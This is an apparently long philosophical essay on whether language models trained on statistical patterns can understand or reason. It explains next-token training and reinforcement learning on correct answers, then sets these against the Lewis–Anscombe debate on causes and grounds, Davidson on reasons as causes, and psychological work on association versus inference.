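# Whether Statistical Association Can Amount to Understanding: Reasons, Causes and Language Models

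## What is being asked, and how language models produce text

Philosophers distinguish between a belief someone holds because of training or habit and a belief she holds because she sees what supports it. For example, two pupils might both tell a teacher that 12 × 12 is 144. The first has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve. The second can work it out: ten twelves are 120, two more are 24, and together they make 144. The teacher couldn't tell them apart by this answer alone, but if she asks for 13 × 12, the first pupil has no entry to recite, while the second can add another twelve to get 156. If the table had misprinted 12 × 12 as 154, the first pupil would have answered 154 just as confidently, but the second could have caught the mistake by working out the answer.

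It seems natural to say that the second pupil understands something the first does not. The question is whether a computer program that gets its abilities from statistical patterns in text could ever be in her position.

How a pupil learned to give an answer is a separate question from what makes the pupil give it now. The second pupil probably chanted the table before she knew what multiplication was, so learning by rote does not rule out understanding later. On most days she too will answer "144" from memory, even though she could work it out.

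"Understanding" also has two senses. Linguistic understanding is knowing what words mean, such as what "times" means in "twelve times twelve". Explanatory understanding is seeing why something is so, as the second pupil sees why the answer is 144, though philosophers disagree about what this seeing consists in.

### From counting words to computing with them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. If it adds "all", the probability that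 the next word is "the" is 0.77. The program answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is part of the text, it gives "Darwin" a high one.

The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The pieces need not mean anything on their own.

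Where do the probabilities come from? In the simplest models, from counting. Suppose that the entire training text consists of three sentences:

- two times two is four
- two times three is six
- three times two is six

A word-pair model records how often each word follows each other word. "Is" occurs three times, followed once by "four" and twice by "six", so the model's estimates are

$$P(\text{four} \mid \text{is}) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad P(\text{six} \mid \text{is}) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

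Given the opening "two times two is", this model uses only the last word, so it favours "six" by two to one. It gets the answer wrong even though the correct answer appears in its training text.

The obvious fix is to count longer sequences of words. A model that counts whole openings will give "four" a probability of 1 after "two times two is", because no other word follows that opening in the text. But "three times three is" never occurs there, so the model has no estimate for what comes next. The first pupil has the same problem with 13 × 12. Collecting more text does not fully solve this, because people keep writing new sentences. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences.

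Word-pair counts are cruder than anything now in use, but they still capture some facts about language and the people who use it. In 9,332 sentences that people typed or spoke to an old restaurant-guide program in Berkeley, "to" followed "want" about two-thirds of the time, which reflects English grammar. "Chinese" followed "want" six times as often as "English" did, which reflects what people in Berkeley wanted to eat.

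Current language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. During training, the program takes a passage, computes probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that comes next in the text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.44 gives an error of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives an error of about 2.5. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over the rest of the text. Nobody writes rules of grammar or a multiplication table into the network, so whatever it can do with grammar or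 multiplication depends on the weights that training produced.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of these models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds a weighted combination of information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a calculation on each vector separately. In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The original design used vectors of 512 numbers and two stacks of six layers each.

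As a result, the same word gets different internal states in different contexts. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier in the passage. The word-pair model uses the same row of counts for "is" wherever it occurs, but in a transformer, the vector for the "is" in "two times two is" can carry information about both numbers and the operation between them. The design allows later layers either to match that information to a memorized sentence or to do something closer to multiplying.

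### Training on whether the answer is right

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually then train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, and afterwards adjust it towards the kinds of response that human judges ranked higher (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

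Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thought the later training made little difference. His paper is a classic statement of the view that a bare language model only generates statistically likely continuations of text. In a footnote, he wrote that a model with further training is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only "slightly perturbed". He had in mind training a model to avoid toxic language, for example, and his description was reasonable for the systems of 2022.

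It fits the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 less well, because their developers also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the program generates attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a detailed first-hand account in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained a pretrained base model on mathematics problems with known answers, programming problems and logic problems. A simple rule checked each final mathematical answer against the known one, and a compiler ran the programs on test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer in their designated places. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

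For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. The training procedure gave each attempt a value by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the reward for layout), the average is 0.25, each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The procedure then raised the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowered it for those in the wrong ones. Over the whole run, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

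The responses also grew much longer, mostly in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain can serve as scratch paper. Millière and Buckner report that models with a chain of thought can solve multi-step problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through the layers. This does not show that the written steps produced any particular answer. In the training that Guo and colleagues describe, a bad argument that reached the right number received the same reward as a good one.

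Jurafsky and Martin list reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method DeepSeek used, among the ordinary parts of training after pretraining. Millière and Buckner write that the most advanced models go through a stage that teaches them to produce a chain of thought.

A model that has gone through reinforcement learning still generates text one token at a time, from a probability for each possible token, so "it only predicts the next word" is accurate about how the model produces text. But those probabilities no longer estimate only how human writing would continue. A perfect predictor of human writing would repeat a popular mistake about as often as people make it, whereas training on correctness discourages the mistake however popular it is. A defender of Shanahan's footnote could reply that most of the model's ability comes from pretraining and the later stage only brings it out. Guo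 and colleagues give this some support when they conclude that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning. How much each stage contributes is unsettled, but in either case the slogan describes only part of the training.

None of this shows that the training turns the first pupil into the second, because a teacher who marks only final answers can reward both for years without finding out which is which.

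### Four things that "statistical" may describe

People who call a language model "merely statistical" may mean its training data, its training objective, the process inside it, or its output. A model can be statistical in one of these respects and not in another, but people arguing over machine understanding often use evidence about one as if it settled the question about another.

Text is full of regularities about which words occur near which, and a language model has to start from these. The regularities are varied. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a program that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" can pick up some mathematics, while one that repeatedly meets "The professor said that he" can pick up a prejudice about professors. But the same data can lead to quite different programs. For example, two programs might both fit the three sentences about multiplication. One stores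 the sentences and looks up the ending. The other converts the number words to numbers, multiplies them and converts the result back. Both give the right last word a probability of 1 in every training sentence, so both have zero error on that objective. We can tell the programs apart only by giving them a new opening, such as "three times three is".

This made-up case doesn't show which kind of program real training tends to produce, but it does show that we can't infer the answer from the training objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to minimise error in predicting tokens does nothing but predict tokens, and so cannot possibly reason. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison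 shows only that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery. Finding out whether token prediction has done so requires examining the trained networks.

Shanahan's argument is better than the fallacy, though readers often confuse the two. He allows that training may produce unexpected internal mechanisms, but he claims that none of them can be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has no access to anything outside the text that it could check its words against. That premise is about the model's contact with the world, and it needs a separate argument. Training on correctness also gives some reason to doubt it, at least for mathematics and programming, where a checker supplies an outside standard during training, even if the finished model has none.

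The data and the objective limit what a network can become. Researchers have proved mathematically that transformers of a given kind cannot solve certain problems without changes to the design or extra steps of written reasoning. These limits rule out some computations, but they don't describe the ones a network actually performs.

Language models are most plainly statistical in their output, but this is the least informative of the four senses. Given the same text, the same network computes the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding effects. Chance enters only when the program draws a token, and an engineer can remove it without changing anything inside the network by having the program always take the most probable token. A process that produces a probability also need not involve guesswork. For example, someone can strictly derive from the rules of dice that a double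 six has a probability of 1 in 36.

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they infer an impressive process from impressive output. Millière and Buckner stress that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Its training text may have contained the test questions, or some superficial feature of the questions may happen to correlate with the right answers.

The two pupils reach their answers by different processes. The first has a stored link from one question to one answer, while the second has a procedure that works for numbers she has never tried. Philosophers and psychologists draw this contrast more exactly with the terms association and inference. The pupils' teacher can only set new sums and listen to the answers. Researchers can also test a language model with new problems, but they can record and alter what happens inside the network as it runs too. Interpretability is the research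 that does this to identify the internal states and computations by which a trained network produces its output.

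## Causes of a belief and grounds for it

There are two ways to explain why the pupil who can multiply believes that 12 × 12 is 144. Her class chanted the table every morning for a year, and she can work out the answer by adding two twelves to ten twelves. Both explanations can begin with "because", but the chanting is a cause of her belief, meaning something that brought it about, while the sum is a ground, meaning a consideration that supports its truth. The chanting alone gives nobody a reason to think that 144 is right, since a class could chant a misprinted answer in the same way.

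In *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* (1960), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis illustrated the two senses of "because" with a sick grandfather. We can say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, or that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, given that he always rises early when he is well. The lobster caused the illness. His staying in bed supports the conclusion that he is ill but didn't make him ill (if anything, the illness kept him in bed). Lewis called the first link Cause and Effect and the second Ground and Consequent.

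The same fact can be a ground for a belief and help cause it. Grandfather's absence from breakfast supports the belief that he is ill, and noticing the absence presumably also led the family to believe it. It's surprisingly hard to explain how a consideration can do both.

### Expecting fire and inferring it

Lewis asked whether repeated experience could turn into reasoning. If a man keeps finding fire where he has seen smoke, he will come to expect fire whenever he sees smoke. Lewis denied that this expectation is an inference. He pointed out that the same process trained people to expect every swan to be white until they saw a black one, and to expect water to boil at 212°F until someone boiled it on a mountain.

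On his account, the man begins to reason when he thinks "since always conjoined, therefore probably connected" and looks for the connection. Once he has discovered what smoke is, he may be able to replace the expectation with a genuine inference. For example, he could work out that smoke drifting over a ridge comes from a fire upwind, even if he has never seen smoke and fire so far apart.

The man who merely expects fire and the man who infers it may have seen exactly the same fires. Both learn from experience, but the past cases simply produce the first man's expectation, while the second man treats them as evidence. Practical success doesn't show which is happening. Lewis allowed that creatures conditioned to enjoy only useful things and avoid only dangerous ones might survive as well as creatures that reason, or better in some circumstances.

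### The argument against naturalism

Lewis used this distinction to attack naturalism, by which he meant the doctrine that nature is all there is and that everything in it happens as part of one interlocking system. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If non-rational causes fully explain why someone holds a belief, that person did not reach it by rational inference.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes fully explain every belief.
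3. So if naturalism is true, nobody has reached any belief by rational inference, including the belief in naturalism.

A non-rational cause, such as the firing of a nerve cell, is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. If the argument works, it shows that nobody could believe naturalism on good grounds. That conclusion would be awkward for people who present naturalism as the outcome of scientific reasoning, but it does not show that naturalism is false.

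The argument depends mostly on its first premise. In the original version of the chapter, in the 1947 edition of *Miracles*, Lewis supported this premise with everyday cases. We pay no attention to a man with delirium tremens who believes that the house is full of rats and snakes. Lewis also imagined two people who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has feared black dogs since being bitten by one in childhood, and this dog is black. Both explanations account for the person's belief, but the one about the childhood bite also discredits it. Lewis concluded that explaining a thought fully by what he then called "irrational causes" always discredits it, and that naturalism does this to all thoughts at once.

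### Anscombe's objections

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis on 2 February 1948 at the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society he presided over. Her paper is the last one in the collection *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She was a Catholic and saw no sufficient reason to accept naturalism, but thought Lewis's argument against it failed.

Anscombe began with the word "irrational". When we think of irrational causes of belief, we think of passion, self-interest or stubborn loyalty to a party. Brain tumours, tuberculosis and jaundice may regularly accompany unreasonable beliefs, but they are not themselves irrational. We dismiss the man with delirium because we already know that people in his condition see things that aren't there. Anscombe argued that a causal explanation counts against a belief only if we know that beliefs with that kind of cause are always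 or usually unreasonable. Naturalists say that beliefs have physical causes, but they don't say that all those causes are of this kind.

This refutes the premise in its 1947 wording, and Lewis accepted the correction. It is a weaker objection to the premise as stated above, which replaces "irrational" with "non-rational". The man conditioned to expect fire is usually right, so the cause of his belief gives no reason to think it unreliable, but Lewis would still deny that he has inferred anything.

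Anscombe next asked what Lewis meant by saying that naturalism threatens the "validity" of reasoning. She argued that we explain what "valid" means by showing people arguments whose conclusions follow from the premises and arguments whose conclusions do not. A complete physiology of the brain would not change those demonstrations. Lewis had complained that, for a naturalist, the finest scientific reasoning is no better than the thoughts a man has because a bit of bone is pressing on his brain. Anscombe agreed that a physiological account of the scientist or of this man would not contain the words "valid" or "true", but said this is because it describes what they say merely as events. To find out whether the scientist's conclusions are rational, we have to examine his argument. Lewis conceded that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant and suggested "veridical" instead.

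Anscombe saw that Lewis could adopt a better position. He could grant that a good argument remains good whatever the physiology behind it, but say that physiological causes prevent anyone from ever believing a conclusion because of a good argument. Someone can write down an excellent argument mechanically, or recite it while being persuaded by something else. If nerve cells account for everything a person says, the person's reasoning seems to explain none of it. Anscombe compared this to a man's claim to have killed an enemy by an act of will, which fails if a bullet through the heart fully explains the death.

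Anscombe replied that Lewis wrongly assumes a belief can have only one explanation. What counts as a full explanation depends on the question. If you ask me why I half-turned towards the door, I may say that I thought I saw a friend coming in. I don't learn this by noticing that two kinds of event regularly occur together, as I might if I were looking for a causal law. Giving reasons for a belief is similar, so discovering causal laws that cover all human behaviour would not show that people's reasons were not their reasons.

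This suggests that "fully explain" means different things in the two premises. If it means giving a complete account of the physical causes, naturalists should accept the second premise, but the first no longer looks obvious. If it means ruling out any other kind of explanation, the first premise is plausible, but naturalism doesn't imply the second. The argument works only if one meaning makes both premises true.

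Anscombe concluded that if someone has good reasons that are "genuinely his reasons" for thinking something, his thought is rational whatever causal statements we make about him. The philosopher Victor Reppert, a defender of Lewis, objected in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007) that calling the reasons genuinely someone's own already makes a claim about what produces and sustains the belief. Anscombe herself allowed that people put up good reasons as a façade for passion or self-interest, but she thought we detect this by asking the person for a more searching account, not by testing a causal law. Reppert seems to be right on this point, because Anscombe's answer explains how we might find out which reasons are genuine but not what makes them genuine.

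### Seeing that one thing follows from another

Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compared the two versions and found that Lewis kept the first six paragraphs, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, and removed the word "irrational" throughout. The new material includes the example of the grandfather and the lobster and a much better statement of the problem. Lewis reasoned that a belief is an event, so it must have a cause, but it is worth having only if it also has a ground. He then asked how the existence of a ground could help to cause the belief, and how the lack of one could prevent it.

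One thought can cause another by association, a link formed when two things occur together. Thinking of parsnips made Lewis think of his first school. He argued that a thought can't cause another simply by being a ground for it. If it could, anyone who thought "this is glass" would have to draw every conclusion that follows from it, whereas we often draw none. Similarly, a pupil may know that ten twelves are 120 and that two twelves are 24 without ever thinking to add them. Lewis therefore proposed that the first thought causes the second by "being seen to be" a ground for it. Readers who disliked the metaphor of seeing could substitute "apprehended", "grasped" or "known".

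He then argued that naturalism has no room for this seeing. He held that an act of knowing must be determined by the thing known, just as hearing must be caused by a noise in the outside world. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I'm not hearing anything. Likewise, if we can explain someone's conclusion without mentioning her insight into what follows from what, she had no insight.

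The comparison supports less than Lewis wanted. The ringing doesn't count as hearing a bell because there is no bell in its explanation. Ordinary hearing also has a physical explanation, running from the bell through the air to the eardrum and the nerves, and nobody takes this to show that we never hear bells. So a physical account of thinking would not rule out knowledge if the thing known had its proper place in that account. But "B follows from A" cannot strike the senses as a sound does, so its proper place is not obvious.

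Lewis also argued that natural selection can only make an animal's responses more useful, and that no improvement in responses could turn them into insight. David Kyle Johnson rejects this in a paper on the website Internet Infidels (2020). On his account, selection favoured larger and more complex brains rather than one lucky response after another, and these brains gradually acquired general abilities, including the ability to form true beliefs. Johnson only sketches how reasoning evolved, but Lewis needed to show more than that a process began without insight, since the pupil who can now multiply may have begun by chanting.

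Johnson also answers Lewis's question about how grounds could make a difference. He claims that explanations by grounds supervene on explanations by nerve cells, meaning that there cannot be a difference in the grounds without some difference in the brain. If so, we can't remove a person's grounds and leave the physical process and its conclusion unchanged. The claim needs a small repair, because the fact that ten twelves are 120 does not depend on anyone's brain, although someone's thinking of that fact and recognising what it supports may. With that change, the reply explains why the two kinds of explanation need not compete. But it applies equally to the man who has only been conditioned, whose expectation of fire depends on his brain as much as anyone's inference does, so it doesn't explain what makes an inference different.

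In the introduction to her 1981 collection, Anscombe stood by her criticisms of the first version but wrote that in making them she had failed to recognise the depth of the problem. She thought the new chapter still had much to criticise, especially because Lewis did not explore the act of knowing on which his case depended. But she credited him with asking what connects grounds with the actual occurrence of a belief, and wrote of that question, "I think we haven't yet an answer".

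### Davidson on having a reason and acting on it

By then, many philosophers had accepted part of an answer from Donald Davidson. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers firmly denied when the paper appeared that a person's reason for acting could cause anything, and Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus. He named Anscombe's book *Intention* among the works he opposed.

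Davidson wrote about action, but his argument also bears on belief. He proposed that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. If I flip a switch because I want to light the room, my reason is that desire and my belief that flipping the switch will light the room. I may also alert a prowler without knowing it. I have performed one action, which we can describe as flipping the switch or as alerting the prowler, but my reason explains it only under the first description.

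A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose James wants to please his mother by going to church and also wants to hear the new organist. Either desire would make sense of his going, but one Sunday he goes only because he wants to hear the organist. Explaining why he went therefore takes more than showing that going was reasonable given his attitudes, since both desires would show that. Davidson argued that we have no good account of "because" here unless it is causal. On his view, James's desire to hear the organist, together with his belief that he could do so by going to church, caused him to go.

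Anscombe held that scientific causes are a matter of observed regularities, while people give their reasons without consulting any. Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons do not rely on laws. But events can be cause and effect even when the words we use for them appear in no law. Suppose the event the mayor complained about caused the event that closed the road. No law connects complaints with closures, but laws about burst pipes and flooding may still cover the same events under other descriptions. In the same way, a single event could be both someone's coming to want something and a change in her brain.

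Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that the argument works by elimination, summarising it as the claim that there is no real alternative to the causal view. Critics have therefore looked for one. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons motivate more strongly. Philosophers who reject the causal view can say that too, so the case of James would not favour either side. Kloosterboer's *Anscombe's Approach to Rational Capacities* describes causal accounts as still the "reigning orthodoxy" about rational capacities and presents Anscombe's approach as the alternative.

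Applied to belief, Davidson's argument supports Reppert's complaint. A pupil can know that ten twelves and two twelves make 144 but give the answer today only because she remembers the chant. She could justify the answer in the same way whether she reasoned or remembered, so the difference must lie in what produces it. But the argument doesn't support Lewis's first premise. If reasons are causes, and the events that are reasons can also be physical events, a full list of a belief's physical causes may already include the person's reasons. Davidson's account is incomplete, as he knew, because a reason can also cause an action in the wrong way. It also leaves open how a thought's content, as opposed to its physical properties, affects what happens next.

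### Machines that respect logic

Some critics of Lewis think computers settle the matter. An AND gate is a small circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the output is "true" exactly when both inputs are, which is the logical rule for "and". Engineers can wire enough gates together to multiply. When someone enters 12 and 12, one voltage causes another, through physical processes alone, until the display shows 144. Yet if she had entered 12 and 13, the display would have shown 156. Lewis had asked how a lack of grounds could prevent a belief from occurring. Here the wrong answer does not occur, because the engineers arranged the circuit so that its physical changes follow the arithmetic.

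Defenders of Lewis reply that conscious people with purposes designed the machine, so its arithmetic may only be passing on their rationality. Internet Infidels' *Causes and Reasons* (2024), though written from the naturalist side, accepts this reply. If human reason did have a source outside nature, that source would also indirectly explain what computers do, so pointing to computers cannot show that human reason has no such source.

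That seems fair as far as the origin of reasoning goes. But Lewis's first premise concerns what explains a belief when someone holds it, and the circuit can multiply without its engineers. It shows that a process can consist entirely of physical causes and still produce results that follow logically from its inputs, but not that the circuit recognizes that they follow. One might also object that its voltages represent numbers only because people interpret them that way, an objection John Searle developed about computer programs in general.

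*Causes and Reasons* uses the example of birds flying over a desert to show that natural processes can produce a systematic correspondence between things without a designer. The birds' shadows on the sand match them in relative size, speed and direction. The example is still some way from reasoning, because shadows don't draw conclusions. The paper suggests more generally that human thinking may itself be a physical, causal process, but one very different in character from the others in nature.

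Language models fall somewhere between the calculator and the shadows. They learn arithmetic through training, but people wrote the training text and built the programs that check the answers. A critic can therefore say that the models' logic is borrowed too, though in a looser sense than the calculator's. A pupil also borrows much of her arithmetic from her teachers, and we don't usually conclude that she cannot reason.

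Having causes neither excludes nor guarantees having reasons, in a brain or in any other physical system. A falling stone has causes but no reasons. People sometimes say that a language model cannot have reasons for its answers because it is only multiplying numbers by weights. This argument relies on Lewis's first premise, and the same argument about nerve cells would imply that neither pupil has reasons. Anyone making a serious objection to language models has to specify which causes produce their answers. A critic might claim, for example, that a model writes "fire" after a description of smoke only because the two words often occurred together in its training text, and that it would do so even if the description made clear that the smoke came from a theatre's fog machine. That could be true of one model and false of another, and we can investigate it by changing the description and by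 examining what happens inside the network.

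## Association and inference

A critic who says that a language model writes "fire" only because that word has so often followed "smoke" is claiming that the model merely associates the words. An association is a tendency for one mental state to bring on another because the two occurred together in the past. An inference is a move from one belief to another that responds to how the content of the first supports the content of the second. If the word "salt" makes me think of pepper, I have made an association. If I know that the bakery shuts at five, see that it is 5:30, and conclude that I'm too late for bread, I have made an inference. I could make this inference even on my first visit to the town.

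In *Non-Inferential Transitions*, the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote a stricter definition from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, for whom an association has "no other property than that of transmitting excitation" from one representation to another. Such a link cannot be true or false. Someone whose thoughts of toucans always bring on thoughts of green has not, by that alone, judged that toucans are green.

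### Hume's custom and what grew out of it

David Hume gave the idea its classic form in the eighteenth century. He asked why we expect a billiard ball to move when another one strikes it. Someone who had seen only one collision wouldn't know what to expect next time, but after seeing a hundred, they would automatically expect the ball to move. Hume argued that the other ninety-nine collisions can't have given us a better argument, because they are all like the first. We can't argue that the future will resemble the past either, since our only evidence is that it has done so before, and relying on that evidence assumes what we are trying to prove. He concluded that repetition gives us a habit of expectation, which he called custom.

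Lewis wanted to distinguish the man who merely expects fire from the man who infers it. For Hume, both men rely on custom, as we all do whenever we draw conclusions from experience about things we have not observed. He treated arithmetic differently, because we can demonstrate that 12 × 12 is 144 by comparing ideas, without relying on experience.

Later associationists hoped to explain much more of the mind this way, and "association" came to cover several theories. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Mandelbaum and Millière revised in July 2025, distinguishes four. Ivan Pavlov's experiment with dogs can illustrate them all. He sounded a bell when he gave the dogs meat powder, until the bell alone made them salivate.

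- On an associationist theory of learning, the dogs changed because the bell and the meat occurred together.
- On an associationist theory of mental structure, the dogs now have a bare link between bell and meat, as opposed to a belief that the bell announces meat.
- On an associationist theory of thinking, the thought of the bell leads to the thought of meat through that link, without any reasoning.
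- On an associationist theory of implementation, the physical machinery underneath consists of connections of varying strength, such as those between nerve cells.

Someone can accept one of these theories and reject the others. Suppose a child's father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The same experiences could lead the child either to link the thought that daddy is home to the thought of dinner, or to believe that if daddy is home, dinner will be ready soon. Conversely, an inference can become an association through repetition. The pupil who can multiply may have worked out 12 × 12 so often that the question now brings "144" to mind without any calculation.

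Mandelbaum (2014) says in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that learning something by association does not imply that it has an associative structure. The argument that a language model can only associate words, because it learned from which words occur together, is invalid for the same reason.

### Learning from errors in prediction

The simplest theory of associative learning makes a link stronger each time two things occur together. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats, published in 1969, showed that this can't be right by demonstrating an effect psychologists call blocking. He first taught rats that a light predicted an electric shock, then added a sound that always came with the light and the shock. When he later played the sound alone, the rats had not learned to expect a shock, even though the two had always occurred together.

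In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking. On their account, animals learn only when what happens differs from what they predicted:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $V$ is the strength of the link between one signal and the outcome, and $\Delta V$ is how much that strength changes on a trial. $V_{\text{total}}$ is the prediction from all the signals present, $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.3, a light that starts at zero and always precedes a shock gains strength like this:

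| Trial | Prediction | Error | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

The changes shrink because there is less error left to correct. After many more trials the light's strength is close to 1. If the experimenter then adds a sound, the total prediction is already close to 1, so there is almost no error and the sound gains almost no strength. The rule also covers unlearning. If the light comes on without a shock after the third trial, the error is −0.657 and the strength falls to about 0.46.

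Researchers train simple neural networks with the delta rule, which is nearly the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the change in a connection's weight as the learning rate times the difference between the desired and actual output, times the activity of the input. When the input is fully on, the two rules are the same.

Next-token training starts from an error of the same form. A language model gives each possible token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If token $k$ comes next, the training error, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, works out as

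$$L = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

To find out how the error depends on each score, we differentiate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for every other token. This is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. Training pushes each score in the direction that reduces the error, so the push is the outcome minus the prediction, as in the rule for rats. Suppose "all" comes next in the earlier example, "So long and thanks for". The model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so its score gets a push of +0.56. The scores for "the", "your" and "that" get pushes of −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08.

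However, the likeness holds only at the output. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the experimenter decides what counts as a signal, and the prediction is the sum of the signals' strengths. Suppose a rat gets a shock after a light alone and after a sound alone, but never after both together. To predict this correctly, each signal would need a strength of 1, yet the two strengths would have to add up to 0. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out the same limit in simple networks. A network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs cannot learn "one or the other but not both".

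A network with layers between its input and output can learn what to treat as a signal as well as how much weight to give it. The training method passes the error backwards through the network and changes each earlier connection according to how much it contributed to the error. The signals a transformer uses to compute its final scores are the results of many layers of calculation on the whole passage, and we can learn very little about those calculations from the rule for the last step.

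Critics and defenders of associationism disagree about whether a system that learns from errors in prediction is still associationist. According to Mandelbaum and Millière, critics such as Jerry Fodor and C. R. Gallistel think that error correction gives up the simplicity that made associationism attractive, while defenders see it as a refinement of the original idea. Much of this disagreement is over the word "associationist". A way to tell an association from an inference in a particular case would be more useful.

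### Breaking a link and changing someone's mind

Psychologists test whether a link between two thoughts is an association or an inference by trying to change it. Extinction, which means presenting one thing repeatedly without the other, can weaken an association. So can counterconditioning, which means pairing something a person likes with something unpleasant, or the reverse. Argument does not weaken an association. For example, if you were sick after eating lutefisk, the smell may turn your stomach for years, even after you learn that someone had poisoned that helping.

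Inferences respond to evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine someone who discovers that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. She will stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana, without first having to see a series of red bananas.

The test is better at ruling out pure association than at confirming it. If an argument changes a response directly, the response was not purely associative. But a response that fades when one thing keeps appearing without the other may or may not have been associative, because repeated absence is also evidence. For example, a sensible person who sees the light come on twenty times without a shock will conclude that the experimenter has switched off the current. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also note that the test doesn't define association. It is a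 way of measuring association, and we have to specify separately what association is.

Mandelbaum applied the test to implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from people's quick responses in sorting or rating tasks. Most psychologists had treated these attitudes as associations. In an experiment by Mann and Ferguson (2015), people read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. They then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire. Their implicit attitude towards him changed from negative to positive at once, without the repeated pairings we would expect it to need if it were an association.

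An associationist could answer that rescuing people from a fire has strong pleasant associations of its own. That reply is harder to make about initiations. People who go through a humiliating initiation to join a group often like it more than people who joined without one, although the humiliation should give the group unpleasant associations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the new members reason unconsciously: I'm not stupid, I would be stupid to endure this for a worthless group, so the group must be good. They add that the effect disappears in people whose self-esteem has been lowered, as it would if those people no longer accepted the first premise. Still, the members may also associate the group with relief at getting through the initiation.

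An experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, controls for the words more directly. Participants read a conditional statement such as "If there's a 3 then there's an 8" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed one half of it for a twentieth of a second, between other images that kept participants from consciously seeing it. Flashing the "if" part made the "then" part easier to process, but flashing the "then" part did not make the "if" part easier. The effect therefore appeared for the valid inference and not for the fallacious one, even though both halves had appeared together in each case.

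This is good evidence that people can infer without noticing it, but an associationist could also reply that associations are often stronger in the order in which we learned them. For example, "salt" brings on "pepper" more readily than "pepper" brings on "salt", and here the "if" part came first. However, learning a link in one direction usually creates some link in the other, which makes it harder to explain why the second condition gave no help at all.

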